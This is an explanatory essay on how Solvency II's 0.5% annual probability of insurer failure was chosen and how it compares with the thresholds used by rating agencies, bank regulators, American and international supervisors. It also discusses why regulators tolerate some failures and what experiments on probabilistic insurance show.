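In 2006 the supervisors' committee CEIOPS asked insurers to calculate their requirements under a draft of the new rules. CEIOPS's *QIS2* (2006), the summary of this second quantitative impact study, covers 514 insurers from 23 countries. The European Commission compared the results with the old requirements to see whether it should raise or lower the 0.5%.

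The new requirement was one to three times the old one for life insurers and 2.5 to 4.5 times for general insurers. Yet the Commission concluded that the industry as a whole already held enough capital. Insurers had long held more than the law required. The new rules also discounted future claims, counting a euro due in ten years as less than a euro due today, which cut general insurers' technical provisions by about 15%.

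A hypothetical general insurer illustrates the combined effect. It has assets of €130 million, technical provisions of €100 million and no other liabilities. Its capital is therefore €30 million, three times its old requirement of €10 million. Under the new rules, its provisions fall to €85 million, so its capital rises to €45 million. Even if the requirement triples to €30 million, the insurer still has 1.5 times the capital it needs.

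The effects on some insurers differed sharply from the averages. The Commission expected that some small general insurers, mostly mutuals or companies with a single line of business, might have to raise money. In two national markets, half of the participating general insurers had less capital than the draft rules required, according to CEIOPS. Some life insurers in countries that recorded assets at historical cost would gain, because their effective requirement would fall by as much as half.

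All of this is weak evidence on whether 0.5% was the right level. CEIOPS warned that the study tested a method and that the results might not correspond to 99.5% confidence over one year. The parameters it supplied were only very roughly calibrated, and participants or their national supervisors chose the correlations between the main risks. Nobody expected insurers to audit their answers. For some life insurers, the formula produced a requirement near or below zero. Several participants asked CEIOPS to explain its calibration.

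CEIOPS also didn't run the study at a failure probability of 0.1% or 1%, so the Commission could not compare the cost of 0.5% with that of a stricter or looser standard. The Commission did learn that a draft formula labelled 99.5% would not force most of the industry to raise capital, which was probably the result that mattered politically.

### Stricter, looser or the same

The European Commission then compared three options, which were keeping the 0.5% standard, tightening it or loosening it. It gave no probability for either alternative, but suggested that the stricter one would correspond to an A rating and the looser one to a BB. More capital would protect policyholders better, but raise insurers' costs and weaken them against foreign competitors. Less capital would do the opposite. The Commission kept 0.5%, which it considered an appropriate balance.

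It also scored each option from 0 to ++ against three objectives. In each cell below, the first mark is for effectiveness and the second for efficiency.

| Option | Harmonised, risk-sensitive standard | Protection of policyholders | International competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.5% | ++ / + | + / + | + / + |
| Stricter | ++ / 0 | ++ / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Looser | ++ / ++ | 0 / ++ | ++ / ++ |

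The looser option has the most plus signs, with ten against seven for the 0.5% option and four for the stricter one. The Commission did not add them up, and it had no obligation to weigh the objectives equally. The 0.5% option has one visible advantage in the table: it is the only one without a zero. But a middle option usually looks balanced between a stricter and a looser one, so the same comparison could have favoured 0.2% or 1% just as easily if that had been the working hypothesis.

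The comparison contains no estimate of what an insurer's failure costs, or of how much extra capital a stricter standard would require. The insurer with normally distributed losses in the previous section needs €103 million of capital to limit its chance of ruin to one in 200. It would need €124 million for one in 1,000, and €93 million for one in 100. For a rough calculation, suppose that holding capital costs 5% of its amount each year.

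Moving from one in 200 to one in 1,000 would then cost about €1 million a year and lower the annual probability of ruin by 0.4 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a failure costs society more than about €260 million. Moving to one in 100 would save about €0.5 million a year and raise the probability by 0.5 points, which is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about €100 million. For this insurer, one in 200 is the best of the three levels if a failure costs between about €100 million and €260 million, but the Commission's comparison does not show whether it does.

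People on different sides of the debate had asked for this kind of work. O'Brien wanted research on whether a 0.5% failure rate and a one-year horizon were optimal. He accepted that such a study would be very demanding, since it would have to include how tight regulation stifles competition and innovation. *Why and how to reform the solvency requirements for European insurers*, which takes a position close to the industry's, called for a cost-effectiveness analysis so that the new rules would not tie up too much scarce capital in insurance.

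*Why and how to reform the solvency requirements for European insurers* treated the industry's survival of the market falls of the early 2000s without any major bankruptcy as reassuring, but O'Brien pointed to the failure of Mannheimer Life in Germany and the near-collapse of Equitable Life in Britain. Estimating what those two cases had cost would have been a natural place to start.

### The Treasury's comparison with banks

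Peter Green, head of the Treasury's financial stability and risk team, gave evidence on the draft directive to the House of Lords Select Committee on European Union in November 2007 (*Examination of Witnesses*, 2007). He said Britain had wanted a regime that accepts some failures and protects policyholders at broadly the same level as bank regulation. He equated that level with a one-in-200 probability of failure over one year.

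This does not fit the European Commission's account from earlier the same year. The Commission reported that capital rules for banks used a 99.9% confidence level for credit and operational risk, or one in 1,000, and that regulators usually justified the stricter figure on grounds of financial stability. Green may have meant a bank's overall chance of failure, which can differ from the confidence level for one type of risk, but he offered no calculation. By late 2007, officials had justified the 0.5% in at least two ways, by the BBB rating and by the banking standard, and the second justification was weak.

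Britain had a practical reason to favour the number, whatever its origin. Green said the aim was to keep the existing British regime and extend it across Europe. Sarah Varney of the FSA told the Select Committee that British requirements already had the same calibration as the SCR, so British insurers' capital should change little if the standard formula delivered that calibration. Her colleague Michael Folger added that about 80% of the British firms in the third impact study already had enough capital, even though the FSA thought the draft formula demanded too much in several areas.

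### From tolerance to estimate

Once the 0.5% was law, the Commission also used it to estimate the risk that a reinsurer defaults. An insurer that buys reinsurance must hold capital in case the reinsurer fails to pay, and the calculation requires the reinsurer's probability of default. This probability normally comes from a credit rating. For certain unrated insurers that meet their own capital requirements, the Commission's detailed regulation of 2015 sets it at 0.5% a year.

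The legislator first decided that a one-in-200 chance of ruin was acceptable. The regulation then uses that tolerated probability as an estimate, treating a company that just meets the requirement as if its actual chance of default were one in 200. This follows only if the calibration is right and supervisors never step in early. The assumption is convenient for a small exposure to an unrated company, but it adds no evidence that such companies default at that rate.

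The latest review of Solvency II ended with Directive (EU) 2025/2, which kept the 99.5% confidence level and the one-year period. In Actuarial Post's *Solvency II review EU must unlock capital for Europe's future*, Angus Scorgie of Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, objected that European insurers must hold much larger capital buffers than American or Japanese ones. He asked for an adequate calibration that would free billions for investment while keeping policyholders' protection very high.

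In 2006, too, critics who found the assumed 40% fall in share prices too severe complained that the method behind it did not match the 99.5% target. The European Commission noted that they did not object to the target itself. Insurers have more to gain from disputing the method than from campaigning publicly for a higher probability of failure. If regulators had cut the assumed fall from 40% to 30%, an insurer with €150 million of shares would have needed €15 million less capital for that risk, and the stated probability of ruin would still have been one in 200.

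## The numbers chosen by rating agencies, banks and other insurance regimes

The European Commission defended its 0.5% partly by comparing it with a BBB rating. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to pay what it owes. From highest to lowest, the grades AAA, AA, A and BBB are "investment grade", and those from BB down are speculative. A plus or minus marks the steps within most grades. To grade an insurer, an agency compares the insurer's capital with the losses it might suffer at several confidence levels, so the agencies have had to choose their own probabilities.

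### Higher levels, similar ratings at Standard & Poor's

S&P Global Ratings, the rating business of the former Standard & Poor's, replaced its 2010 criteria for insurers' capital in November 2023. The old criteria had four confidence levels, one each for BBB, A, AA and AAA. The new criteria also have four. The presentation that introduced them, S&P Global Ratings' *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy* (2023), lists both sets:

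| Rating attached to the old level | Old level | Chance of a larger loss | New level | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 97.2% | 1 in 36 | 99.5% | 1 in 200 |
| A | 99.4% | 1 in 167 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 |
| AA | 99.7% | 1 in 333 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |
| AAA | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

S&P expected the new criteria to change only about 10% of its insurance ratings, mostly by one step, with more upgrades than downgrades, even though the new levels look far stricter.

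Part of the explanation is that the levels apply to each risk separately. S&P raised them so that it could give insurers more explicit credit for diversification, since an insurer's risks are unlikely to all go wrong in the same year. According to S&P Global Ratings' *What is Risk-Based Capital in Insurance?*, this credit offsets the higher charges for single risks.

This can happen, for example, to an insurer with two unrelated risks, each with normally distributed losses and a standard deviation of €40 million. At the 97.2% level, each risk needs €76 million of capital, and a formula that simply adds them gives a total of €153 million. At the 99.5% level, each needs €103 million, but a formula that treats them as unrelated gives a total of only €146 million. The capital requirement is therefore lower even though the confidence level is higher. With €153 million, the insurer's chance of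 ruin is about 1 in 290, much lower than the 1 in 36 implied by the 97.2% level. This is an extreme case, because the first formula gives no credit for diversification.

S&P sets its three higher levels by multiplying the charge for a one-in-200 year by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.65, according to MetLife Investment Management. A fixed multiple can match a stated probability for only one shape of distribution. S&P would label an insurer that holds 1.65 times its 99.5% VaR as having a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin. The chance is 1 in 94,000 if the insurer's losses are normally distributed, and 1 in 840 if they follow the Student t distribution used earlier, which has more frequent extremes.

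Natural catastrophes are an exception to S&P's stated probabilities. S&P bases its capital charge for them on a one-in-200-year event at the lowest level and a one-in-500-year event at the highest. An insurer can therefore pass the one-in-10,000 test without enough capital for a one-in-1,000-year hurricane.

The charges also depend on judgement. S&P proposed that, at the 99.5% level, American insurers hold capital equal to 30% of their reserves for workplace injuries. It had taken that figure largely from Solvency II, adding its view that the American market was more volatile than Europe's. After insurers objected and S&P looked at more recent American data, it halved the charge to 15%. An insurer with €200 million of these reserves therefore needed €30 million less capital for the same nominal one-in-200 year. S&P Global Ratings' *RFC Process Summary* (2023), which recounts this change,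 calls the capital calculation a starting point and warns that small adjustments to it create "a false sense of precision".

### AM Best's margin above one in 250

AM Best, an agency that rates only insurers, uses less extreme probabilities and asks strong companies for a margin on top. Its main measure is Best's Capital Adequacy Ratio (BCAR), which AM Best (2022) defines as

BCAR = 100 × (available capital − required capital) / available capital

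AM Best calculates the score with required capital at several VaR levels. These are the best three results:

| Assessment | BCAR |
|---|---|
| Strongest | Above 25 at 99.6% |
| Very strong | Above 10 and up to 25 at 99.6% |
| Strong | Above 0 at 99.5%, but no more than 10 at 99.6% |

AM Best uses the 99% and 95% levels to sort weaker insurers. One reason it gave for using several levels is that a single VaR does not describe the tail beyond it (AM Best, 2017). It also calculates a 99.8% level, but uses it to assess an insurer's risk management rather than its balance sheet.

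An insurer with a score of 25 has a third more capital than it needs to survive a one-in-250 year. If its losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €40 million, it holds €141 million and has a 1-in-4,900 chance of ruin. With the Student t distribution, it holds €195 million and the chance of ruin is about 1 in 570.

AM Best (2018) also uses a longer horizon than Solvency II's one year. It measures the risk that claims reserves prove too small over the whole period until the final payment, which for some liability claims comes decades later. AM Best's 99.5% is therefore a tougher test than Solvency II's 99.5% for an insurer whose claims take a long time to settle.

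AM Best used to publish a guide that matched BCAR scores with likely ratings. It dropped the guide when it redesigned the measure, because people in the industry gave the score too much weight (Carrier Management, 2016). The score is now one input to an assessment of balance-sheet strength, along with liquidity, the quality of reinsurance and other factors. AM Best then combines this assessment with operating performance, business profile and risk management to reach a rating (AM Best, 2024).

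These other factors lower the balance sheet assessment of most life and annuity insurers that pass AM Best's hardest probability test. *Strong Annuity Market Growth Shifting Life/Annuity Insurers' Risk Profiles* reports that nearly two-thirds of the life and annuity insurers AM Best rates have a BCAR in the strongest category, but fewer than one in five have balance sheets that AM Best considers strongest overall.

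### Does BBB mean 0.5% a year?

Neither agency's model clearly equates 99.5% with a BBB rating. The BBB level in S&P's old criteria was 97.2%, far from 99.5%, although diversification could narrow the gap. S&P's new lowest level is 99.5%, but it applies to single risks. The American Academy of Actuaries (2011), which advised American regulators on their own capital rules, points out that ratings are relative rankings and that agencies do not base them on any specific probability of default.

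Agencies do publish how often companies with each rating have defaulted. Sheridan (2026), writing for the Australian bond broker FIIG, gives five-year default rates from S&P's latest study of companies worldwide, along with the equivalent figures for 2019. The last column converts each one to a constant annual rate.

| | Default within five years | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| A−, 2019 figure | 0.68% | 0.14% |
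| A−, latest figure | 0.41% | 0.08% |
| BBB−, 2019 figure | 3.44% | 0.70% |
| BBB−, latest figure | 2.31% | 0.47% |
| Solvency II's tolerated probability | 2.48% | 0.50% |

The match is good on the latest figures, but only for BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Companies rated BBB or BBB+ should default less often. The annual equivalent also overstates the risk in the first year, because companies usually pass through lower ratings before they default.

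Older records support the same conclusion. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives yearly default rates for all investment-grade companies together. The rate averaged 0.09% from 1981 to 1992, with a high of 0.21% in 1989. Even if every default had come from a BBB company, BBB companies would have had to make up less than a fifth of the investment-grade total to average 0.5% a year.

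The 0.5% therefore looks more like the weak end of BBB than a typical BBB company. Even that depends on the edition used, since the BBB− figure fell by a third between the two. S&P's old BBB and A levels left 2.8% and 0.6% uncovered, and these lie between the 2019 and latest five-year figures for BBB− and A−. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests the old levels fitted several years of defaults better than one year's.

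A bond default also differs from the ruin of an insurer. A company defaults when it misses a payment of interest or principal, while an insurer can use up its capital and keep paying claims for years. S&P's corporate records include insurers, but these contribute few defaults. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) reports that no insurer rated by S&P defaulted in the four years to 2024. The long-term average default rate for financial companies of every grade was 0.52%, but that figure covers banks, lenders and other financial firms as well as insurers.

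AM Best's record covers only insurers. It counts an American insurer as impaired once the authorities publicly place it under official control, which can happen before any claim goes unpaid. *Best's Impairment Rate and Rating Transition Study*, which covers 48 years, found that no insurer rated by AM Best became impaired in 2025. One year without impairments is too little evidence to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, particularly when the companies hold different amounts of capital.

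### Why insurers hold more than the law requires

Most large insurers aim well above BBB. Reinsurance News reports that S&P gives an AA rating to nearly half of the large international insurers it reviewed in 2026.

Customers are the main reason. A manufacturer that buys liability cover may claim on it 20 years later, and its broker does not want to have recommended an insurer that fails before then. Large brokers employ security teams to vet insurers. In a profile published by ICMIF, a federation of mutual and cooperative insurers, AM Best describes itself as the main agency these teams use. Corporate buyers often set a minimum rating, commonly A−. Many reinsurance contracts let the buyer cancel or demand collateral if the reinsurer's rating falls below an agreed grade, so a downgrade can reduce a company's business and available cash just when it is short of capital.

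These buyers in effect hold insurers to a lower probability of ruin than the law does. Households rarely check ratings, so an insurer that sells only car and home policies faces less of this pressure, and its customers depend more on the legal minimum.

Insurers also use ratings to set their own capital targets. The American Academy of Actuaries describes companies that use corporate bond default rates to choose a target probability, such as 0.5% or 0.1% a year. They use bonds from all industries because too few insurers have defaulted to support an estimate. Their targets therefore largely reflect defaults by companies outside insurance.

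### One in 1,000 for banks

Like Solvency II, the international rules for banks are based on a tolerable probability of insolvency, but they use a lower one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts the rules, explained its reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). A bank could in theory lose its entire loan portfolio in a single year, but the committee considered it economically inefficient to hold capital for such an unlikely event. It therefore set capital requirements to keep the probability that credit losses make a bank insolvent at a level supervisors would accept.

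Leaving out an adjustment for the length of a loan, the capital required per euro lent is

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

PD is the share of borrowers that default in an average year, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. The N term gives the share of borrowers that default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. The last term subtracts expected losses, which the bank should already have covered with provisions.

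Consider a bank with €1 billion of loans, a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and an R of 0.2. In the one-in-1,000 year, 14.6% of borrowers default and the bank loses €65 million. Capital has to cover only the loss beyond the €4.5 million the bank expected, so it needs about €61 million. If the committee had used Solvency II's 99.5% confidence level, the bank would need €38 million.

The committee acknowledged that 99.9% might seem high. It chose that level partly because some of the capital that counted towards the requirement absorbs losses less well than shareholders' money, and partly to protect against errors in the model and in banks' own estimates of probability of default and loss given default.

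The bank in the example illustrates the second reason. If it has underestimated its borrowers' risk and the true PD is 1.5%, its chance of using up its capital is about 1 in 330. If the true PD is 1.8%, the chance is 1 in 200. An error of less than one percentage point can therefore raise a bank's annual chance of failure from the intended 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Neither of the European Commission's two reasons for the 0.5% concerned this kind of error, so an insurer that aims at 1 in 200 and makes a similar mistake has a higher chance of failure than that.

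The 99.9% in this formula covers only credit losses. The committee also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, which kept the rule simple enough for many countries to use. It therefore assumed that every bank has many small loans and that one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, drives their losses. A bank that lends mostly to one industry or to a few big borrowers is more likely to fail than the formula implies, and the committee left the bank and its supervisor to deal with that risk.

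### American formulas without an overall target

American state regulators, who set common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), introduced a risk-based capital formula for life insurers in 1993 and later added formulas for general and health insurers. The American Academy of Actuaries found that none of the three formulas has an explicit safety level for the company as a whole. Many of the separate charges within them do, and the life formula shows how much those levels vary. For charges with a 95% level, the remaining 5% is spread evenly over the period in the last column.

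| Risk in the life formula | Safety level | Period | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths under group policies | 95% | 3 years | 1 in 59 |
| Disability, medical and long-term care claims | 95% | 5 years | 1 in 98 |
| Deaths under individual policies | 95% | 10 years | 1 in 195 |
| Guarantees on variable annuities | Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | Until the policies end, for example 30 years | n/a |

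The same 95% amounts to very different annual probabilities depending on the period, and for individual life policies it comes close to the European one in 200. The periods differ because insurers need longer for some policies than for others to raise prices or cut dividends when claims turn out badly.

Regulators set the capital charge for common stock to cover losses with 95% probability, and the charge for bonds to do so with 92% probability within each rating class. The academy estimates that this gives over 96% for bonds as a whole. It could not identify a statistical basis for other charges, such as the 10% that general insurers must hold against money due from reinsurers. The charges for life insurers' general business risks, such as lawsuits, were often "best guesses".

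The formulas then treat the main categories of risk as either perfectly correlated or unrelated. The academy concluded that it is virtually impossible to work out what overall level the life formula now implies.

Regulators set their intervention points by studying real companies. For life insurers, they calculated the ratio of capital to required capital for an initial sample and decided which of those companies they ought to act against. For general insurers, they checked whether the formula would have flagged companies that later failed, and whether it would have wrongly flagged healthy ones. As in Europe, intervention becomes stronger as an insurer's capital falls. An insurer must submit a plan when its capital falls below twice a benchmark called the authorised control level. Regulators can order corrective action at 1.5 times the benchmark, may take control of the company at the benchmark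 itself, and must do so at 70% of it.

This method has an advantage over a stated probability, because regulators can see which companies a threshold catches and judge whether those are the right ones. But it works only where enough companies have failed for regulators to learn from them, and only if future failures resemble past ones. The public also can't tell how much risk of failure regulators have accepted. The academy admitted that the lack of a stated target could be seen as a weakness, but it didn't regard Solvency II as fully scientific either. It thought the 99.5% rested largely on judgement, and that even an attempt to find the economically best level would end in a judgement call.

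The NAIC is revising the framework. Its *Risk-Based Capital Preamble* calls for equal capital for equal risk, with consistent safety levels and periods unless the nature of the business justifies a difference. It still describes the formula as a way to find weakly capitalised companies, not as a target. The *Risk-Based Capital Model Governance (EX) Task Force Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that the task force adopted a revised preamble in June 2026.

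Part of the industry wants US risk-based capital (RBC) rules to remain without a standard safety level like Solvency II's. In Insurance Business' *US regulators reframe 'equal capital for equal risk' in RBC overhaul*, Jeff Alton of the Reinsurance Association of America argued for an "early monitoring system" instead.

According to the NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Model Governance (EX) Task Force March 24, 2026, Minutes* (2026), task force chair Jon Godfread raised a more basic concern, that technical groups sometimes spend a year or two on detailed modelling before commissioners ask what problem the work is meant to solve. He wanted commissioners to settle such policy questions first. Judith French, Ohio's insurance director, replied that she could not choose a direction without the technical advice. Both have a point, since choosing a tolerated probability sensibly requires some idea of what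 it would cost to meet.

### A global standard with the European number

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its Insurance Capital Standard applies to insurance groups that operate across borders. The IAIS's *Insurance Capital Standard Calibration document* (2024) aims to explain the charge for each risk, but takes as given the overall target of a 0.5% probability of insolvency over one year.

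To find the one-in-200 rise in death rates, the association asked insurers for at least ten years of data on actual and expected claims. It assumed that the gap between the two follows a normal distribution and multiplied its standard deviation by 2.58. Then it adjusted the answers:

| Region | Rise in death rates that the data supported | Rise adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6% | 10% |
| China | 13% to 27% | 15% |
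| Other developed markets | 10%, later 12.5% | 12.5% |
| United States and Canada | Too little data | 12.5% |

Experts added the margin for Japan out of prudence. Under a normal distribution, a 10% rise there would be a 1-in-117,000 event. The experts evidently did not trust the distribution for events that rare, and with only about a decade of data they had no reason to. In China, by contrast, the association chose a figure near the bottom of its range.

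Even rounding changes the probability that claims will exceed a charge, so two charges with the same 99.5% label can offer different levels of protection. For short-term medical policies, claims typically vary by 8%, which gives a 1-in-200 stress of 21%. The association rounded this down to 20%, which is about a 1-in-160 stress. For another type of health policy, it rounded 18% up to 20%, which is about a 1-in-470 stress.

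The association used Solvency II's stresses for short-term policies that pay a long-lasting income after illness, because only one insurer could supply ten years of figures. It justified this by their shared target of 99.5% over one year. S&P also drew on Solvency II for its first charge on workplace injuries, and the European Commission had used S&P's ratings to support the 0.5% probability of insolvency. Several institutions now use that number, but they copied from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

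| Body or rule | Measure | Level | Horizon | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings | VaR for each risk | 99.5%, 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99% | One year | Makes credit for diversification more explicit |
| AM Best | VaR | 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.6% | Until final payment, for claims reserves | A single VaR does not reveal the tail |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | VaR for credit losses | 99.9% | One year | Weaker forms of capital; errors in estimates and models |
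| NAIC | Percentiles and tail averages for single risks | Often 92% to 96%; no overall level | Three years to the end of the policies | Thresholds for finding weak companies |
| IAIS | VaR | 99.5% | One year | Taken as given |
| Solvency II | VaR | 99.5% | One year | No regime prevents every failure; rough match with BBB |
| Swiss Solvency Test | TVaR | 99% | One year | Reflects the size of extreme losses |

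## Why regulators accept that some insurers will fail

The bodies in the table above chose different probabilities of insolvency, but none chose zero. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, gave its reasons in a September 2003 paper, *Reasonable Expectations: Regulation in a non-zero failure world*. It defined a non-zero-failure regime as one that "does not aim to remove all cases of firm failure" (quoted in Cartwright, *Reasonable expectations, (un)reasonable assumptions, and banking regulation*). According to The Lawyer's *Command and control*, the FSA's Consumer Panel had noted that people might expect more of regulation than it could reasonably deliver.

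### The official case

Investment Executive's *Onus partly on consumers, FSA says* (2003) lists the FSA's reasons for accepting that some firms will fail. Consumers should take responsibility for their decisions, and competition requires that firms can fail. The FSA also had limited resources, which it wanted to spend on the riskiest firms, and the law required it to secure appropriate, not complete, protection for consumers. The last two reasons are specific to the FSA. The wider case, which the European Commission and the FSA's successors have also made, is that capital costs money, nobody can reduce the risk of failure to zero, failures keep firms and customers careful, and the victims can be compensated.

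The European Commission argued in a 2007 memo, reproduced by Civile.it, that making insurers safer costs policyholders and the whole economy more. It said requiring insurers to hold capital for a large meteor hitting a major European city would therefore make no sense. Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, argues more generally that trying to prevent all harm to consumers would be prohibitively expensive and would stifle innovation and competition.

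The meteor example makes the choice look easier than it is, because such an impact is so unlikely that even a one-in-2,000 standard would not require insurers to hold capital for it. The example therefore doesn't help anyone choose between one in 200 and one in 2,000.

In *Making risk-based regulation effective*, a speech he gave as the FSA's chairman, McCarthy called avoiding all failure an impossible goal and said that pursuing it has many undesirable consequences. The Commission's memo cites studies in which CEIOPS attributed failures mainly to poor management and bad decisions about risk, rather than to a lack of capital as such. Beyond some point, then, extra capital probably adds less safety than a capital model predicts, and a supervisor might prevent more failures by replacing a reckless chief executive than by requiring more capital.

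The argument about discipline is the most open to dispute. The FSA thought that occasional failures encourage customers to be more careful, which makes worse trouble less likely later. Owners and managers also have a reason to be careful if they can lose their company, but that only requires shareholders to lose money, not policyholders. And some policyholders can't respond to the threat of failure. A pensioner who bought an annuity 15 years ago may be unable to switch even after spotting a problem. Cartwright, writing about banks, argues that the FSA built its approach on questionable assumptions and that customers may sometimes legitimately expect a rescue.

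Compensation makes failure easier to accept. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which has supervised British insurers since 2013, wants a failing insurer to leave the market in an orderly way, by running off its policies or transferring them to another company. If that does not work, policyholders can turn to the national compensation scheme. But the scheme weakens the argument about discipline, because customers have little reason to avoid a risky insurer if the scheme will pay their claims in full.

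Accepting that some insurers will fail also suits regulators, because no single failure need count against them. The PRA states that a firm's failure does not automatically mean that regulation has failed, which is fair, since any regime that tolerates failures will have some. But regulators do not always stress the possibility of failure when they describe their work. In January 2026 the PRA told insurers' chief executives that its enduring aim was to provide security to policyholders "in good times and bad" (Truran and Khan, 2026, *Letter from Gareth Truran and Shoib Khan*), which a policyholder could easily mistake for a guarantee.

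### Balancing the cost of capital against the cost of failure

Of the four arguments, only the one about cost can produce a number. Suppose an insurer holds capital K, and each euro of it costs c a year, which is the return the owners demand beyond what the insurer earns by investing it. Suppose also that the probability of ruin within the year is exp(−K/s). The constant s is the scale of the loss tail, so every extra s of capital cuts the probability of ruin to about 37% of its previous value. Lundberg's bound has the same shape, with s equal to 1/R. If a failure costs society L, the expected total cost per year is

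cK + L exp(−K/s)

More capital raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when one more euro of capital costs exactly as much as it saves:

c = (L/s) exp(−K/s)

Since exp(−K/s) is the probability of ruin, this gives

best probability of ruin = cs/L

Suppose c is 6%, s is €20 million and L is €240 million. These figures are invented, but they happen to reproduce the European standard. With them, cs is €1.2 million, which is 0.5% of L. The insurer needs €106 million of capital, which costs €6.4 million a year. Another €1 million of capital would cost €60,000 a year and reduce the expected loss from failure by almost exactly the same amount.

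With c and s unchanged, the best probability falls in proportion as L grows:

| Social loss from a failure, € million | Best annual probability of ruin | Capital needed, € million |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| 120 | 1 in 100 | 92 |
| 240 | 1 in 200 | 106 |
| 480 | 1 in 400 | 120 |
| 2,400 | 1 in 2,000 | 152 |
| 24,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 198 |

With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in L adds only €46 million of capital, so protection against very costly failures looks cheap. If the probability of ruin were instead inversely proportional to the cube of capital, as it roughly is for extreme losses under the Student t distribution used earlier, a tenfold increase in L would raise the best amount of capital by 78% and cut the best probability of ruin by a factor of only 5.6.

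Small mistakes in the tolerated probability matter little in the illustrative case. The total cost is €7.6 million a year at 0.5%, and only 3% to 5% higher at 0.25% or 1%. Large mistakes cost more, especially lenient ones. Choosing 0.05% would raise the total by 22%, while choosing 5% would more than double it. Someone who knows L only to within a factor of ten therefore has good reason to lean towards strictness.

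L measures the additional harm caused by an insurer's failure, such as a family being unable to rebuild, the cost of winding up the company, and businesses closing because they cannot replace their cover. It is hard to estimate partly because it differs from the amount of unpaid claims, since a house that has burned down is lost whether or not the insurer pays. Like VaR, the formula also does not account for how much money is missing after a failure.

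The cost of capital can also be disputed. If part of the 6% is tax, for example, that part is revenue to the government, so the cost to society is lower than the cost to the insurer. At 3%, the best probability in the example would be one in 400. Insurers have an interest in quoting a high cost of capital because it justifies a higher tolerable probability of insolvency.

The formula supports a single probability for all insurers only if L grows in proportion to s. An insurer ten times as large as the one in the example, with s at €200 million, should have a one-in-200 chance of ruin if its failure costs €2.4 billion. If the failure costs more, perhaps because no competitor is big enough to take over its policies, the probability should be lower. British supervisors allow for such differences mainly in ways other than changing the probability. Before the PRA opened, it planned to sort about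 1,000 insurers by the impact of their failure, according to COVER's *PRA will not operate 'zero-failure' regime for insurers*. The PRA also holds that the appropriate degree of protection varies with the product and the policyholder, and it singles out annuities and employers' liability cover as policies whose interruption could do serious harm.

Officials who negotiated Solvency II had little information for such a calculation. In November 2007 Lord Kerr asked at the House of Lords Select Committee on the European Union whether the Treasury could properly assess the directive's impact without an overall judgement of costs and benefits. Peter Green of the Treasury replied that the assessment would be imperfect and that his team would keep refining it. Michael Folger of the FSA said he could not be fully confident about costs and benefits until the detailed rules were complete, possibly in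 the second half of 2010, by which time the 0.5% was already law.

### Insurance that might not pay

The loss from a failure also depends on how much policyholders mind the risk of one. Psychologists and economists have studied this through "probabilistic insurance", a policy that leaves a small chance that the insurer will not pay a valid claim. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in 1979, with a policy that refunded the premium if the claim went unpaid. *Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) removed the refund, which made the policy more like one from an insurer that might go bankrupt.

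Researchers asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a one-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay at most $700 for full insurance. The researchers then described a policy under which, after a fire, the insurer draws a two-digit number and refuses to pay if it matches the last two digits of the owner's social security number. The median student would pay at most $500 for this policy, which has a 1% chance of not paying after a fire.

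Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, predicts a discount of about 1%. A student who would pay at most $700 for full insurance considers buying it at that price and going without it equally good. The new policy provides full insurance in 99% of fires and none in the other 1%. A small chance of swapping one equally good option for the other should hardly matter, apart from the wasted premium. Under one common assumption about how people value money, the theory predicts a price of $693. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 such assumptions, some with extreme risk aversion, and the largest discount was 1.4%.

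They explain the larger discounts with prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. One version replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65)

A fire with a probability of one in 200 then gets a weight of 5.2%. A fire that the insurer does not pay for has a probability of one in 20,000 but gets a weight of 1.2%, which is about 23% of the first weight. The student therefore behaves as if the insurer would refuse to pay after 23% of fires, instead of 1%, and demands a discount of about 23%.

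These students answered hypothetical questions, and people may choose differently when their own money is at stake. Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues therefore used real payments in *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance* (2014). They told 181 participants, mostly students in Germany, to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800 with a 5% risk of theft. One participant, drawn at random, would receive the €800 in real money, minus any loss from theft.

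Each participant named the most they would pay for each of four policies, which differed only in the chance of non-payment, from 0% to 3%. A sealed envelope held the price of each policy. Anyone who had offered at least that much would buy at the envelope price rather than their own, so participants had no reason to understate or exaggerate. Balls drawn from a bingo cage then determined whether a thief had taken the coins and whether the insurer paid.

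| Study | Participants and cover | Chance of non-payment | Median discount demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakker and colleagues | 86 students, $125,000 house | 1% | 29% |
| Wakker and colleagues | Same students, $250,000 house | 1% | 31% |
| Wakker and colleagues | 144 students, car insurance | 1% | 30% |
| Wakker and colleagues | 75 money managers, foreign investment | 1% | 25% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 168 participants willing to insure, €800 of coins | 1% | 9% |
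| Zimmer and colleagues | Same participants | 2% | 26% |
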